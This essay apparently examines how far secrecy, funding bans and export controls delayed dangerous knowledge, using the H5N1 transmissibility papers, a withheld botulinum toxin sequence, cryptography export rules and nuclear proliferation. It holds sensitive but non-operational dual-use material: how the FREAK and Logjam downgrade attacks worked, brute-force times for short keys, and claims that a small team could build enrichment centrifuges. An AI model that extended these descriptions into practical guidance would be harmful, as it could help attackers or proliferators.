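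Nobody had the authority to choose who would receive the withheld details. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* cites this as a major obstacle, since one laboratory was in the Netherlands and the journals had readers everywhere. The 22 participants in the February WHO meeting could not find a workable system. It would have had to distribute the details to laboratories worldwide, under different national laws, and keep them confidential. Some participants also thought that a knowledgeable scientist could easily work out what was missing, because the teams had used well-known methods.

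Countries where H5N1 was circulating supplied virus samples to foreign laboratories under an international agreement, reached only in 2011 after years of difficult negotiation, and expected to share in the benefits. If the United States had withheld results that could help those countries recognise a dangerous strain, they might have stopped sending samples. The NSABB gave this risk to international cooperation as one reason for changing its mind.

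By then, Fouchier and Kawaoka had also revised their papers, and the board had met both of them and received a classified security briefing. The majority concluded that neither paper gave instructions for a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. Science News (2012) presents the decision as depending only on whether Fouchier's ferrets died after catching the airborne virus. The board agreed unanimously that Kawaoka should publish in full, but split 12 to 6 over Fouchier. The six thought that his paper could still help someone cause harm in the near future, and that public health laboratories were not yet equipped to make much use of it. The majority still said that the paper should leave out details that would allow someone to build a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.

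### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. European Union rules require a licence to send certain sensitive technology outside the EU, including technology related to dangerous H5 flu viruses. Dutch officials decided that sending a manuscript to *Science* in Washington counted as an export. According to Enemark, no European government had ever required such a licence for a journal paper. Fouchier thought the rules' exemption for basic scientific research covered his work, and at one point he planned to submit the paper without a licence. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* that an official had told *Nature* that submitting it without one could bring up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000.

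Fouchier applied under protest, and the minister granted the licence on 27 April, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). That was four weeks after the NSABB's second vote, but only one week after the American government accepted the board's advice. If *Science* would have waited for the American government's decision anyway, the licence delayed the paper by a week. The journal then took eight weeks to review and print it.

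The licence may have mattered more as a precedent. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, which meant, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, that similar studies would need a licence in future. An appeal court annulled the ruling in 2015, but on procedural grounds (Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015). The annulment therefore left unsettled whether a government can treat a journal article as an export.

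Enemark suggests a licence that would let authors send their findings to selected recipients, so that governments would not have to choose between censoring a paper and letting everyone read it. The WHO meeting had found a similar arrangement impractical, though a government with more than a few weeks to prepare might manage it.

### The pause in research

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause work that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, as well as experiments with the ferret-transmissible viruses they already had. The pause did not apply to publishing papers, and other H5N1 research continued. The researchers had planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted 369.

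Even then, some scientists could not resume work. Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume* notes that the scientists meant to restart only in countries with clear rules, and that the United States, the largest funder of flu research, did not yet have any. Kawaoka had to wait because he depended on American money, according to WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013). The government issued its rules for funding such work on 21 February 2013, so the pause lasted at least 398 days for laboratories like his.

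The year-long pause delayed these laboratories' next findings by about a year, or less if they used the time to prepare. The NIH said that it and the other American agencies that conducted or funded such research would also observe the pause. But the scientists who signed on to the pause came from fewer than a dozen countries, and a laboratory elsewhere with its own funding could have continued the work.

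### What the delays bought

The delay in publication gave the board time to correct its judgement. In December it believed that the papers described something close to a weapon, but by the end of March most of its members no longer did. If the board had had to make a final decision in December, it would have recommended withholding the details of two papers that most members later judged safe and useful enough to publish. Six members still thought in March that the details of Fouchier's paper should be withheld.

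On 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider, the American government also issued a general policy on research that others could misuse. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, points out that this policy revived a recommendation the board had made in 2007. The government might eventually have acted on it without the row over H5N1, but had not done so in five years.

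The pause contributed more to the funding rules of February 2013, since the researchers were waiting for them. The rules required officials above the funding agency to review any proposal likely to make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals. A project had to meet seven conditions, and Epstein considers the most important to be that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Building a virus that could not evolve naturally would create the danger that the research was meant to study. An NIH committee also recommended stricter laboratory precautions, including a rule that nobody should work alone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Security*.

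The researchers themselves decided when to end their pause. According to MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*, Fouchier said that all 40 signatories believed the benefits of the work outweighed the risks, as one would expect of people judging their own work. *Nature* argued in an editorial that the question was still open. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had served on the NSABB, wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

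The delay did very little to keep the method from a capable laboratory. Three months before the government made its request, Fouchier's talk in Malta had revealed that the experiment could succeed, and the board itself wanted the journals to print the main conclusion. The techniques were familiar. The two teams had also reached their results by different routes and found different sets of genetic changes, so another team did not need to reproduce either set exactly. Virologists who started work after the Malta conference would have had nine months to succeed without the missing details before Fouchier's paper appeared in June. If they had not finished by then, they could read those details in the paper.

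David Franz, a member of the board, was more worried about amateurs and terrorists. They would have found it much harder to work out the missing details, but they would also have struggled to use the full paper. Since both papers were eventually published, secrecy could have delayed even these readers by six months at most. A longer delay would have required permanent redaction and continued secrecy from everyone who had already read the details, including the journals' reviewers, the board and the participants in the WHO meeting.

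### A toxin whose sequence stayed out of print

In October 2013, Stephen Arnon and Jason Barash of the California Department of Public Health reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, found in bacteria from a baby with botulism. Their tests suggested that existing antitoxins would not work against it, so they described the discovery but withheld the gene sequence until there was a treatment.

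The sequence seems to have become public in late 2014, a little over a year later. Government scientists had tested the toxin, apparently a hybrid of known types, and found that an antitoxin already in stock neutralised it, so no new treatment was needed.

Arnon and Barash had a much better chance of keeping their secret than the flu researchers. Their laboratory had the bacteria, and a rival could not work out the sequence from the published description. They had also said from the start what would end the secrecy, whereas nobody had set such a condition for the flu papers. But the secrecy made it harder for other scientists to check whether the toxin was new, and it may have prolonged the mistake. It was meant to gain time for a treatment, but the treatment turned out to exist already, and it is hard to name anyone the secrecy delayed.

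### From papers to funding

The NSABB complained in 2012 that a finished manuscript was a poor place to start controlling dangerous research. An experiment that is never done has no results to leak, and American policy has since concentrated on deciding which experiments the government will pay for.

In 2014 American government laboratories admitted that staff had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these incidents involved making a virus more dangerous, but on 17 October the White House stopped funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to spread among mammals. Agencies could make exceptions for urgent work. The pause lasted 38 months, until the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new system of review in December 2017. During that time officials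 commissioned a study of risks and benefits, the National Academies held two public meetings, and the NSABB drew up recommendations. As with the H5N1 pause, it is hard to find a rival whom the pause delayed.

The government broadened its rules in May 2024. Epstein thinks the new version left a serious gap by dropping the condition that a virus must be one that nature could produce. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly work that gives a germ harmful new abilities, and to write a stricter policy. They completed it on 20 July 2026.

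The 2026 policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, instead of sending them for extra review. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for a group that campaigns against such research, explains in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) why he believes it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Projects that might produce a forbidden result, but are not clearly banned, go to an independent panel. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), those who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to explain how they would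 apply the policy.

Some scientists who favour tighter control dislike the wording of the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford, said it could prove too loose or too strict, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it would discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remained on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

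A funding ban may delay a discovery for longer than a redacted paper would, because other laboratories cannot fill in the missing details of work that nobody has done. An American ban also excludes a large share of the people who might have made the discovery, because the United States has paid for so much of the world's flu research. But it cannot stop foreign laboratories with their own money, or private American ones. The law firm Jones Day (2026) quotes the policy's statement that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all such research by American organisations.

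## Export controls on cryptography

After outsiders rediscovered GCHQ's secret of public-key cryptography in 1976, the American government could not realistically keep the method from other countries, but it could still make encryption products hard to buy. Until 2000, American companies generally needed the government's permission to sell strong encryption abroad, and often could not get it. The controls kept almost no knowledge from anyone, but they probably left foreign users of some American software with weak encryption about four years longer than necessary. They also weakened much of the software Americans used.

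### Why the government treated encryption as a weapon

For decades after the Second World War, soldiers, diplomats and spies were almost the only people who used cryptography. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, which are easiest to read when they are unencrypted. Its deputy director, Barbara McNamara, defended export controls at a June 1999 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, The Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002). She recalled that American codebreakers had discovered Japan's plan to invade Midway Island in advance. She said that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted, and that the NSA would lose crucial information if its targets began to encrypt them.

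American law put encryption on the Munitions List, alongside weapons. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study that Congress had requested, describes how licensing worked. The State Department ran the Munitions List, took advice from the NSA, and had no deadline for deciding on an application. It could refuse on broad grounds of national interest, and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department ran a less strict list for goods with both civilian and military uses. It had to decide within 120 days, needed specific grounds to refuse, and had to consider whether foreigners could buy something equivalent elsewhere. Companies wanted their products on the Commerce Department's list because the government reviewed a product there once and then mostly did not interfere with its sales.

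A company usually talked to the NSA before it applied for a licence, and learned what it would have to change. By the time it applied, officials knew the product well and could decide within a few weeks, so they could claim that they were quick and approved nearly everything. Companies replied that this left out the months of negotiation and the products they had never submitted because officials had warned them not to bother. One firm had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had called the licence a formality.

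Some products faced looser rules. Banks could get strong encryption for moving money because the government wanted the world's financial system to be secure. Products that only checked a user's identity, or showed whether someone had altered a message, went automatically to the Commerce Department's list. The controls targeted confidentiality, the feature that would stop the NSA from reading a message.

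### The relaxations of 1992 to 2000

An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits, and a longer key is harder to guess. Much of the argument between the government and the industry was about how many bits the keys in exported products could have.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys can move to the Commerce Department's list after a quick check |
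| Late 1996 | The Commerce Department takes over all commercial encryption, and companies can export 56-bit products if they agree to develop key recovery within two years |
| 1998 | Companies can export 56-bit products to most countries after one review, without that promise |
| January 2000 | Companies can export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, except to seven countries |
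| October 2000 | The government drops most remaining restrictions on sales to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union |

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* details the changes from 1996 onwards. As a compromise, the Clinton administration let companies export stronger encryption if a third party kept a way to unlock the messages, so that police with legal authority could read them. This arrangement was called key recovery. The administration had tried something similar in 1993 with Clipper, a chip for encrypted telephones whose keys the government would hold, but few customers wanted it. In 1998 it largely gave up on using export rules to promote key recovery.

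The US government gave up most of the remaining controls a little over a year later. Diffie and Landau's *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* attributes this to several pressures. American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad, and businesses needed encryption to trade over the internet. Volunteers in many countries were writing open-source software, which anyone can read and change, so a foreign programmer could easily add the encryption that an American version lacked. The government had also become a large buyer of commercial software, and its own rules discouraged companies from making the secure products it needed.

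Congress was also about to loosen the controls. A bill to do so had passed five House committees when Vice President Al Gore announced the new policy in September 1999. By giving way, the administration retained the power to write the rules, and it used that power to keep some restrictions on foreign governments and on equipment built for large communications networks, which Diffie and Landau call the main target of American eavesdropping.

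### What a 40-bit key protected

A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number. Someone who tries the keys one after another will find the right one, on average, about halfway through. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, but a computer can test keys very quickly.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, answered a public challenge to decrypt an order form sent through the Netscape web browser. He used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, and found the key in eight days after trying slightly more than half the possible keys. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same job in eight days on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. It tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all.

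The same speed gives the following times for other lengths.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 830,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | about 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | about 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years |

56-bit keys were less safe than the table suggests, because an attacker could use many computers or build one for the purpose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit message in less than a day in January 1999, months after the government had eased the rules for 56-bit products. According to Banisar (1999), in *Stopping Science*, the group used its own $300,000 machine together with a network of computers on the internet. Nobody could have tried all the 128-bit keys by either method.

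Diffie and Landau write that in 1992 a personal computer could already have cracked a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. This seems optimistic, since the computer would have needed a quarter to half the speed of the $83,000 machine of 1996. But by the mid-1990s, 40 bits was almost certainly too short to keep out a determined amateur. The National Research Council looked for a technical reason for choosing 40 bits, found none, and thought the number was probably a political compromise.

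Even so, the NSA had reason to worry about 40-bit encryption if enough people used it. The student's machine needed about a week per message, so it could have decrypted about fifty a year. A machine a thousand times faster would still have needed eleven minutes per message. Diffie and Landau point out that an agency sifting through the world's communications has to decide in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording. Although 40-bit encryption could not protect a company from a single student, its use on a few per cent of the world's messages would have been a serious obstacle to the NSA.

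### What the National Research Council found

The National Research Council's study is the best evidence on whether the controls worked. Its sixteen-member panel included many former officials, and thirteen members received security clearances. Opponents of the controls expected the panel to side with the government, but it recommended loosening the controls. It did not, however, conclude that they had failed.

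According to the panel, delay was one of the two main purposes of the controls. (The other was to give the government a way to monitor and influence the products companies developed.) Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose access to more and more communications in the long run, but wanted to postpone that loss.

The panel judged that the controls had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". It gave three reasons. The controls had clearly reduced American sales of encryption abroad. American companies accounted for more than half the world's sales of information technology, so restricting them was bound to affect what people used. And very few foreign companies had filled the gap with ordinary software that had encryption built in. A government study in January 1996 had found no foreign general-purpose programs with this feature. The lack of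 foreign substitutes is the strongest of the three reasons, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their word processor or browser rather than look for a separate program.

The controls did not stop the major powers from getting cryptography, because they designed their own, as the United States did. Some of the NSA's foreign targets already used encryption that was unbreakable in practice. The panel expected that big corporations and rich governments would build their own cryptography if they had to, while small companies and poor governments would depend on what they could buy.

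The panel also could not tell how much of the low use of encryption abroad was due to the controls. Americans were free to buy encryption of any strength at home, but most did not use it either. The panel thought the most probable explanation was some combination of the controls and a lack of interest in security.

Comparing the use of encryption in the United States with its use abroad would understate the effect of the export controls, because companies often sold Americans the same weak products that they exported. The controls therefore affected Americans too, and no other group could have shown what people would do without them.

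### Counting products

Critics of the controls preferred to count encryption products. By 30 March 1996, Trusted Information Systems, a computer security company, had found 1,181 worldwide, including American ones, and considered the foreign products about as good as the American ones. When it briefed the panel, it had found 450 foreign products.

The company had brochures for every product on its list but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products themselves. The panel read some of the foreign brochures and found elementary mistakes. One British program accepted a key only one character long. A Danish program used eight-character keys, which many people would probably choose from letters of a single case. That gives about 209 billion combinations, fewer than a 40-bit key has. But the panel did not think American security products were better on average, so these mistakes do not show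 that foreign buyers were worse off.

Researchers at George Washington University published another survey on the day of the 1999 Senate hearing. They counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used encryption too strong for an American company to export without government approval. An Estonian company, Cybernetica, used the American rules in its advertising: "Strong crypto. Long keys. No export restrictions." Other countries clearly had good cryptographers, since foreigners had submitted ten of the fifteen designs then competing to become the next American government encryption standard.

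Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobbying group for the American computer industry, had paid for the survey. A New York Times article in the Senate Commerce Committee record pointed out that the survey offered no evidence of how much people abroad used encryption. McNamara told the senators that foreign products were often less widely used, less secure and harder to use than people claimed. The NSA had an interest in making that argument, but the researchers had no usage figures to contradict her.

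The surveys are good evidence that a foreign buyer who wanted strong encryption could find some. They provide little evidence about the NSA's main concern, which was how widely strong encryption would spread abroad. The National Research Council argued that two copies of a good encryption program abroad were no plausible threat to national security, but that 20 million might be.

### The delay in knowledge

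The NSA tried to restrict research before it concentrated on products. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) recounts that in the late 1970s an NSA employee warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers on public-key cryptography might break the export laws. Stanford consulted its lawyers, and the talk went ahead. The NSA also put a secrecy order on a patent application by University of Wisconsin professor George Davida, but later lifted it.

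From 1980, researchers could choose to send their papers to the NSA before publication. By 1996 the agency had asked for only a few changes, and the National Research Council saw no lasting effect on academic work. The government had published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit encryption method it adopted in 1977, and companies worldwide could copy it.

The rules on published knowledge eventually became hard to defend. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* contained working computer code and came with a floppy disk of the same code. When the engineer Philip Karn asked whether he could export them, the State Department allowed the book but not the disk. Cryptographers objected that terrorists could type in the code from the book. The National Research Council saw some logic in the decision because typing takes effort and introduces mistakes, and officials hoped that several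 small obstacles would add up. But a competent programmer could have typed in the code and corrected the mistakes within a few weeks at most.

Export controls did almost nothing to delay knowledge of a cryptographic method once researchers had published it. They may have discouraged some research that would have led to new methods. Diffie and Landau say that the controls did affect research, but do not estimate how much.

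### The delay in getting strong encryption

People who were willing to download a separate program hardly had to wait either. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program for encrypting email with public keys. Someone else posted it on the internet, and it quickly spread abroad. The government investigated Zimmermann for possible violations of the export laws from 1993 to January 1996, then dropped the case without charging him. Reinhold (1999) listed websites from which anyone in the world could download PGP and similar programs in *Strong Cryptography*, an essay against the controls. He argued that drug cartels and terrorist groups could get strong encryption, even if some weren't using it.

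The US government never found a good way to apply export rules to the internet. In a 1994 letter, the State Department suggested that a website could comply by keeping its encryption software in a folder whose name changed every few minutes and posting a notice that the software was only for Americans and Canadians. Foreigners could read both the notice and the new name, so these steps would not have stopped them from downloading the software.

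People who relied on the encryption in ordinary American software had to wait much longer. By February 1996 Netscape was selling a boxed version of its browser in the United States and Canada that could use 128-bit keys. The version anyone could download, including people abroad, was limited to 40-bit keys. Selling one version everywhere would have been cheaper, so Netscape would presumably have sold the stronger version abroad if the government had let it. The rules did not generally allow this until January 2000, so the controls delayed strong encryption for these users by about four years.

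Some foreign users got strong encryption sooner. From 1997 American companies could export products with long keys for financial transactions, so a foreign bank's customers could check their accounts over a strongly encrypted connection. Reinhold's list of websites also includes Fortify, a free Australian program that restored full-strength encryption to exported copies of the Netscape browser. Anyone who knew about Fortify could get around the controls in a few minutes, but most browser users had probably never thought about key length.

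### Did the controls hold back adoption for twenty years?

Banisar, a lawyer who worked for privacy groups, made the much larger claim in 1999 that the NSA and its allies had delayed the widespread adoption of encryption "for over twenty years". He was describing the effect of everything the agencies had done, which included pressuring researchers, influencing technical standards and lobbying for new laws as well as controlling exports. IBM's original design for DES had a 128-bit key, for example, and Banisar says IBM shortened it to 56 bits at the NSA's insistence. He offers no measurement to support the figure of twenty years.

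The formula for delay gives a test of his claim. Encryption was still not in widespread use when Banisar wrote, so for the delay to have exceeded twenty years by then, people would have had to adopt it widely before 1979 in the absence of interference from the agencies. In 1979, DES and RSA were about two years old. Some companies might have adopted encryption earlier than they did, but the general public had almost nothing to encrypt, because few people had a computer at home and there was no web for shopping or banking.

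Diffie and Landau similarly claim that the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of cryptography, and succeeded for forty. By their account, cryptography was almost entirely a military technology at the start of that period. The policy was easy to maintain while hardly any civilians wanted cryptography. It collapsed within a decade when large numbers of them began to want it in the 1990s.

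The slow adoption of encryption after 2000 also suggests that the controls were not the main obstacle. American law had allowed companies to export strong encryption in retail products since that year, but Google did not encrypt every Gmail user's connection by default until January 2010, and WhatsApp did not finish introducing end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading messages, until April 2016. Cost, inconvenience and a lack of demand must account for much of the delay.

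The controls could still have had an effect after they ended. The National Research Council thought they had held back common encryption standards, which help different products work together. Reinhold argued they had kept encryption out of operating systems and delayed electronic commerce. If companies had built strong encryption into their products in 1995, programmers and customers might have come to expect it sooner.

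A reasonable guess is that export controls delayed ordinary use of encryption by zero to five years. Ordinary people began to have a use for encryption in about 1995, when they started going online in large numbers, and the main controls ended in 2000. The delay could have been longer only if the controls continued to hold back habits and standards after they ended. It could have been close to zero if most people would have ignored encryption anyway.

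### Weaker products at home

The law did not limit the encryption Americans could use among themselves, but the export controls affected them too. An American company that made half its sales abroad could either support two versions of a program or sell the weaker one everywhere. A second version was fairly cheap to write but expensive to market and maintain for years, and its existence made it clear to foreign customers that they were getting an inferior product.

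Many companies therefore settled for weak encryption. Far more Americans used the free 40-bit version of Netscape's browser than the boxed version with longer keys, because downloading it was much easier. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected many would not. The FBI, which wanted to be able to read suspects' messages, told the Council's panel that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products within the United States.

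The controls even affected products they were not meant to cover. Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of people logging in to a computer network, could also encrypt messages. To avoid breaking the rules, most sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code, including the code it needed to check identities.

Estimates of the financial cost vary too widely to be much use. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market, which might have been anywhere from a few hundred million dollars a year, counting only products sold for their encryption, to many tens of billions, counting every product that might have included some. Reinhold cites an Economic Strategy Institute estimate that the controls would cost the American economy between $37 billion and $96 billion over five years.

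### FREAK and Logjam

Some of the weak encryption lasted longer than the rules that had produced it. To qualify for easy export in the 1990s, a product had to use a short secret key, and any public key it used to exchange that secret key could be no longer than 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than secret ones to give the same protection, because an attacker can use mathematics to work backwards from the public key instead of guessing. American programmers added these "export-grade" options to web servers so that foreign browsers could connect to them. After 2000 hardly anyone needed the options, but many servers still offered them.

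In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker exploit these options. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on an encryption method. An attacker on the same network, such as a café's, could intercept the browser's request for strong encryption and replace it with a request for the export-grade kind. The server would then send a 512-bit key. The browser should have refused this kind of key, which it had not requested, but programming errors caused several popular browsers to accept it. The attacker could break the key in several hours on rented computers for around $100, then read or alter whatever passed between the browser and the site. About a third of the websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable, including the NSA's.

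Logjam, which another group of researchers announced that May, worked in a similar way against the key-agreement method that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. It exploited a weakness in the rules that browsers and servers followed to agree on a method, so it did not need an error in the browser. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break into a connection in about a minute.

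There is no public evidence that criminals made much use of either flaw. Browser makers fixed both by rejecting such short keys, fifteen years after American companies had last needed to offer them.

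## Materials and practical skill: why few countries have the bomb

Eighty-one years after Hiroshima, nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Governments still classify bomb designs, but secrecy can't fully explain why there are fewer. It delays only countries that have, or will soon have, the material, the skilled people and the wish for a bomb.

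### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, American officials used the term "Nth country" for whichever country might get the bomb next. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began studying how hard it would be for such a country to design one. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reconstructed the project from heavily censored reports. Livermore gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. When they arrived, none of the three had training in the main subjects that bomb designers use, and they knew little even about reactors.

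The three could read anything unclassified and ask Livermore's staff to run calculations and experiments that relied only on published methods. A committee answered their questions in writing, so that no one's expression could reveal that they had guessed right, and it never volunteered information. James Frank, a weapons designer who helped run the experiment, compared the committee to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether this road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way. The three needed security clearances because American law would treat their own ideas as secret.

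Livermore expected the work to take a year. The physicists submitted their design in December 1966, and the laboratory gave them the results of an imaginary test the following April. The committee then held a party to welcome them as the sixth nuclear country. Because the work was part-time at first, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) puts the total effort at about three person-years, almost half of which went on writing reports. The physicists chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it interested them more, and admitted that they could have designed the other much sooner.

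It is less clear how well the bomb would have worked. Frank told Dobson that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, notes that this is vague and suspects the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most. He adds that two Livermore reviewers reached different numbers than the designers did and thought the designers' confidence in the yield was unjustified. He also found no evidence in the laboratory's 1967 summary that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to work as planned. In the 1969 report, however, Frank lists the success of the experiment as a fact that staff could mention in public. The laboratory evidently thought the design would work, but censors have removed the figures that would show how well.

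The experiment left out most of the labour of building a bomb. Livermore excluded plutonium production, engineering and manufacture from the physicists' task. According to an estimate in the summary, the plutonium plants would cost about $60 million to build and around $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. The physicists also had Livermore's computers and were unusually able. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and said that these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

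Even so, if three beginners needed three years, secrecy about bomb designs could hardly delay a country with good physicists by more than that by the mid-1960s. It might not delay the country at all if its designers worked while other people built the plutonium plants, as happened in the Soviet Union.

### How much depends on skill

MacKenzie and Spinardi doubt that documents like those Dobson and Selden produced are enough to build a bomb. They argue that tacit knowledge is also important, and their first example is Los Alamos. In The Independent, they write that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected trouble getting enough plutonium or enriched uranium, but not in turning it into a bomb. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working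 on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also drew on weapons designers' accounts of their work. Designers could not simply calculate whether a new weapon would work, and relied partly on judgement, which juniors acquired by submitting proposals to more experienced colleagues. Nuclear tests then showed designers where their judgement had been wrong. On this view, a country that stopped testing could lose some of its skill even if it kept every drawing. Frank made a similar point in his introduction to the Livermore briefings, saying that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to pass on understanding.

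The time later countries took also suggests that building a bomb requires more than following instructions, since countries with good information should otherwise have been much quicker than the Americans. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, yet its first test came more than five years after it decided to build a bomb in January 1947. The Soviet Union had the plans and took four years. But these countries spent much of that time producing plutonium, so the dates can't establish how long their designers would have needed if the material had been ready.

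The size of Los Alamos is also weak evidence of how many people a bomb requires. The laboratory was in a hurry, was the first to attempt the work, was developing two types of bomb at once, and had no reason to find out how few people could do the job. The record of first tests also suggests that a government can acquire enough skill for a crude bomb by the time it has the material. The first tests of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all produced large explosions. North Korea's first test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, which was low for a bomb but still a nuclear explosion.

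MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is more convincing for weapons that have to be small, reliable and powerful. Wellerstein thinks the hardest part of design since the Manhattan Project has been gaining any confidence that the weapon will work as expected, and that American and Soviet designers gained that confidence from thousands of tests. A lack of skill may also stop a small group that would never have a government's laboratories or years to practise, as Aum Shinrikyo's trouble with sarin suggests.

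When a lack of practical skill delays a country, secrecy accounts for little of the delay. Even if every drawing from Los Alamos were public, a new team would still have to learn to machine plutonium safely. Another government can lengthen the delay only by keeping its own experts from working abroad, and even then the new team can learn by trial and error.

### Centrifuges that a small team could build

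The hardest step in making a bomb is producing the plutonium or enriched uranium, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). The first American enrichment plants were enormous and used more electricity than a large city. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium in a much smaller building, by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards.

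Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, did a great deal to spread centrifuge technology. After the Soviet army took him prisoner, he helped develop an efficient centrifuge in the Soviet Union. He was released in 1956, rebuilt the centrifuge from memory, and worked on it at the University of Virginia from 1958 to 1960. The American government then classified centrifuge research and told Zippe that, as a foreigner, he could no longer take part. But his final report of July 1960 was unclassified, and copies had gone to laboratories and libraries. British engineers based their programme on the report. Many years later, the head of Iraq's centrifuge programme got a copy from an Italian who had been on the original mailing list.

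American officials had worried about centrifuges even before Zippe arrived. In 1954 the State Department objected when Brazil tried to acquire some from West Germany, an objection that the National Security Archive describes as an early example of a policy of denial. Brazil still had its machines running by 1959, although they were an inferior type that it wanted for research and training. Union Carbide, an Atomic Energy Commission contractor, concluded in a report that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small plant for a few weapons, but would need foreign help to do it quickly. The Archive published the report in *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk*.

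R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had advised the State Department, told MIT News in *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Australia's team began with two engineers and had three to six researchers during its first three years. Brazil's later programme started with perhaps ten to twenty people.

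In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp argues that nearly every country could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials. Ordinary workshops have improved since then, and he thinks the technical barrier disappeared gradually during the 1970s and 1980s. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes his estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year, perhaps for as little as $20 million. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria, so other governments might not notice it.

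If Kemp is right, export controls can't keep the bomb from a competent government for long. He thinks they can still hold back more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and hinder governments that are bad at running research, such as Libya's and possibly Iraq's.

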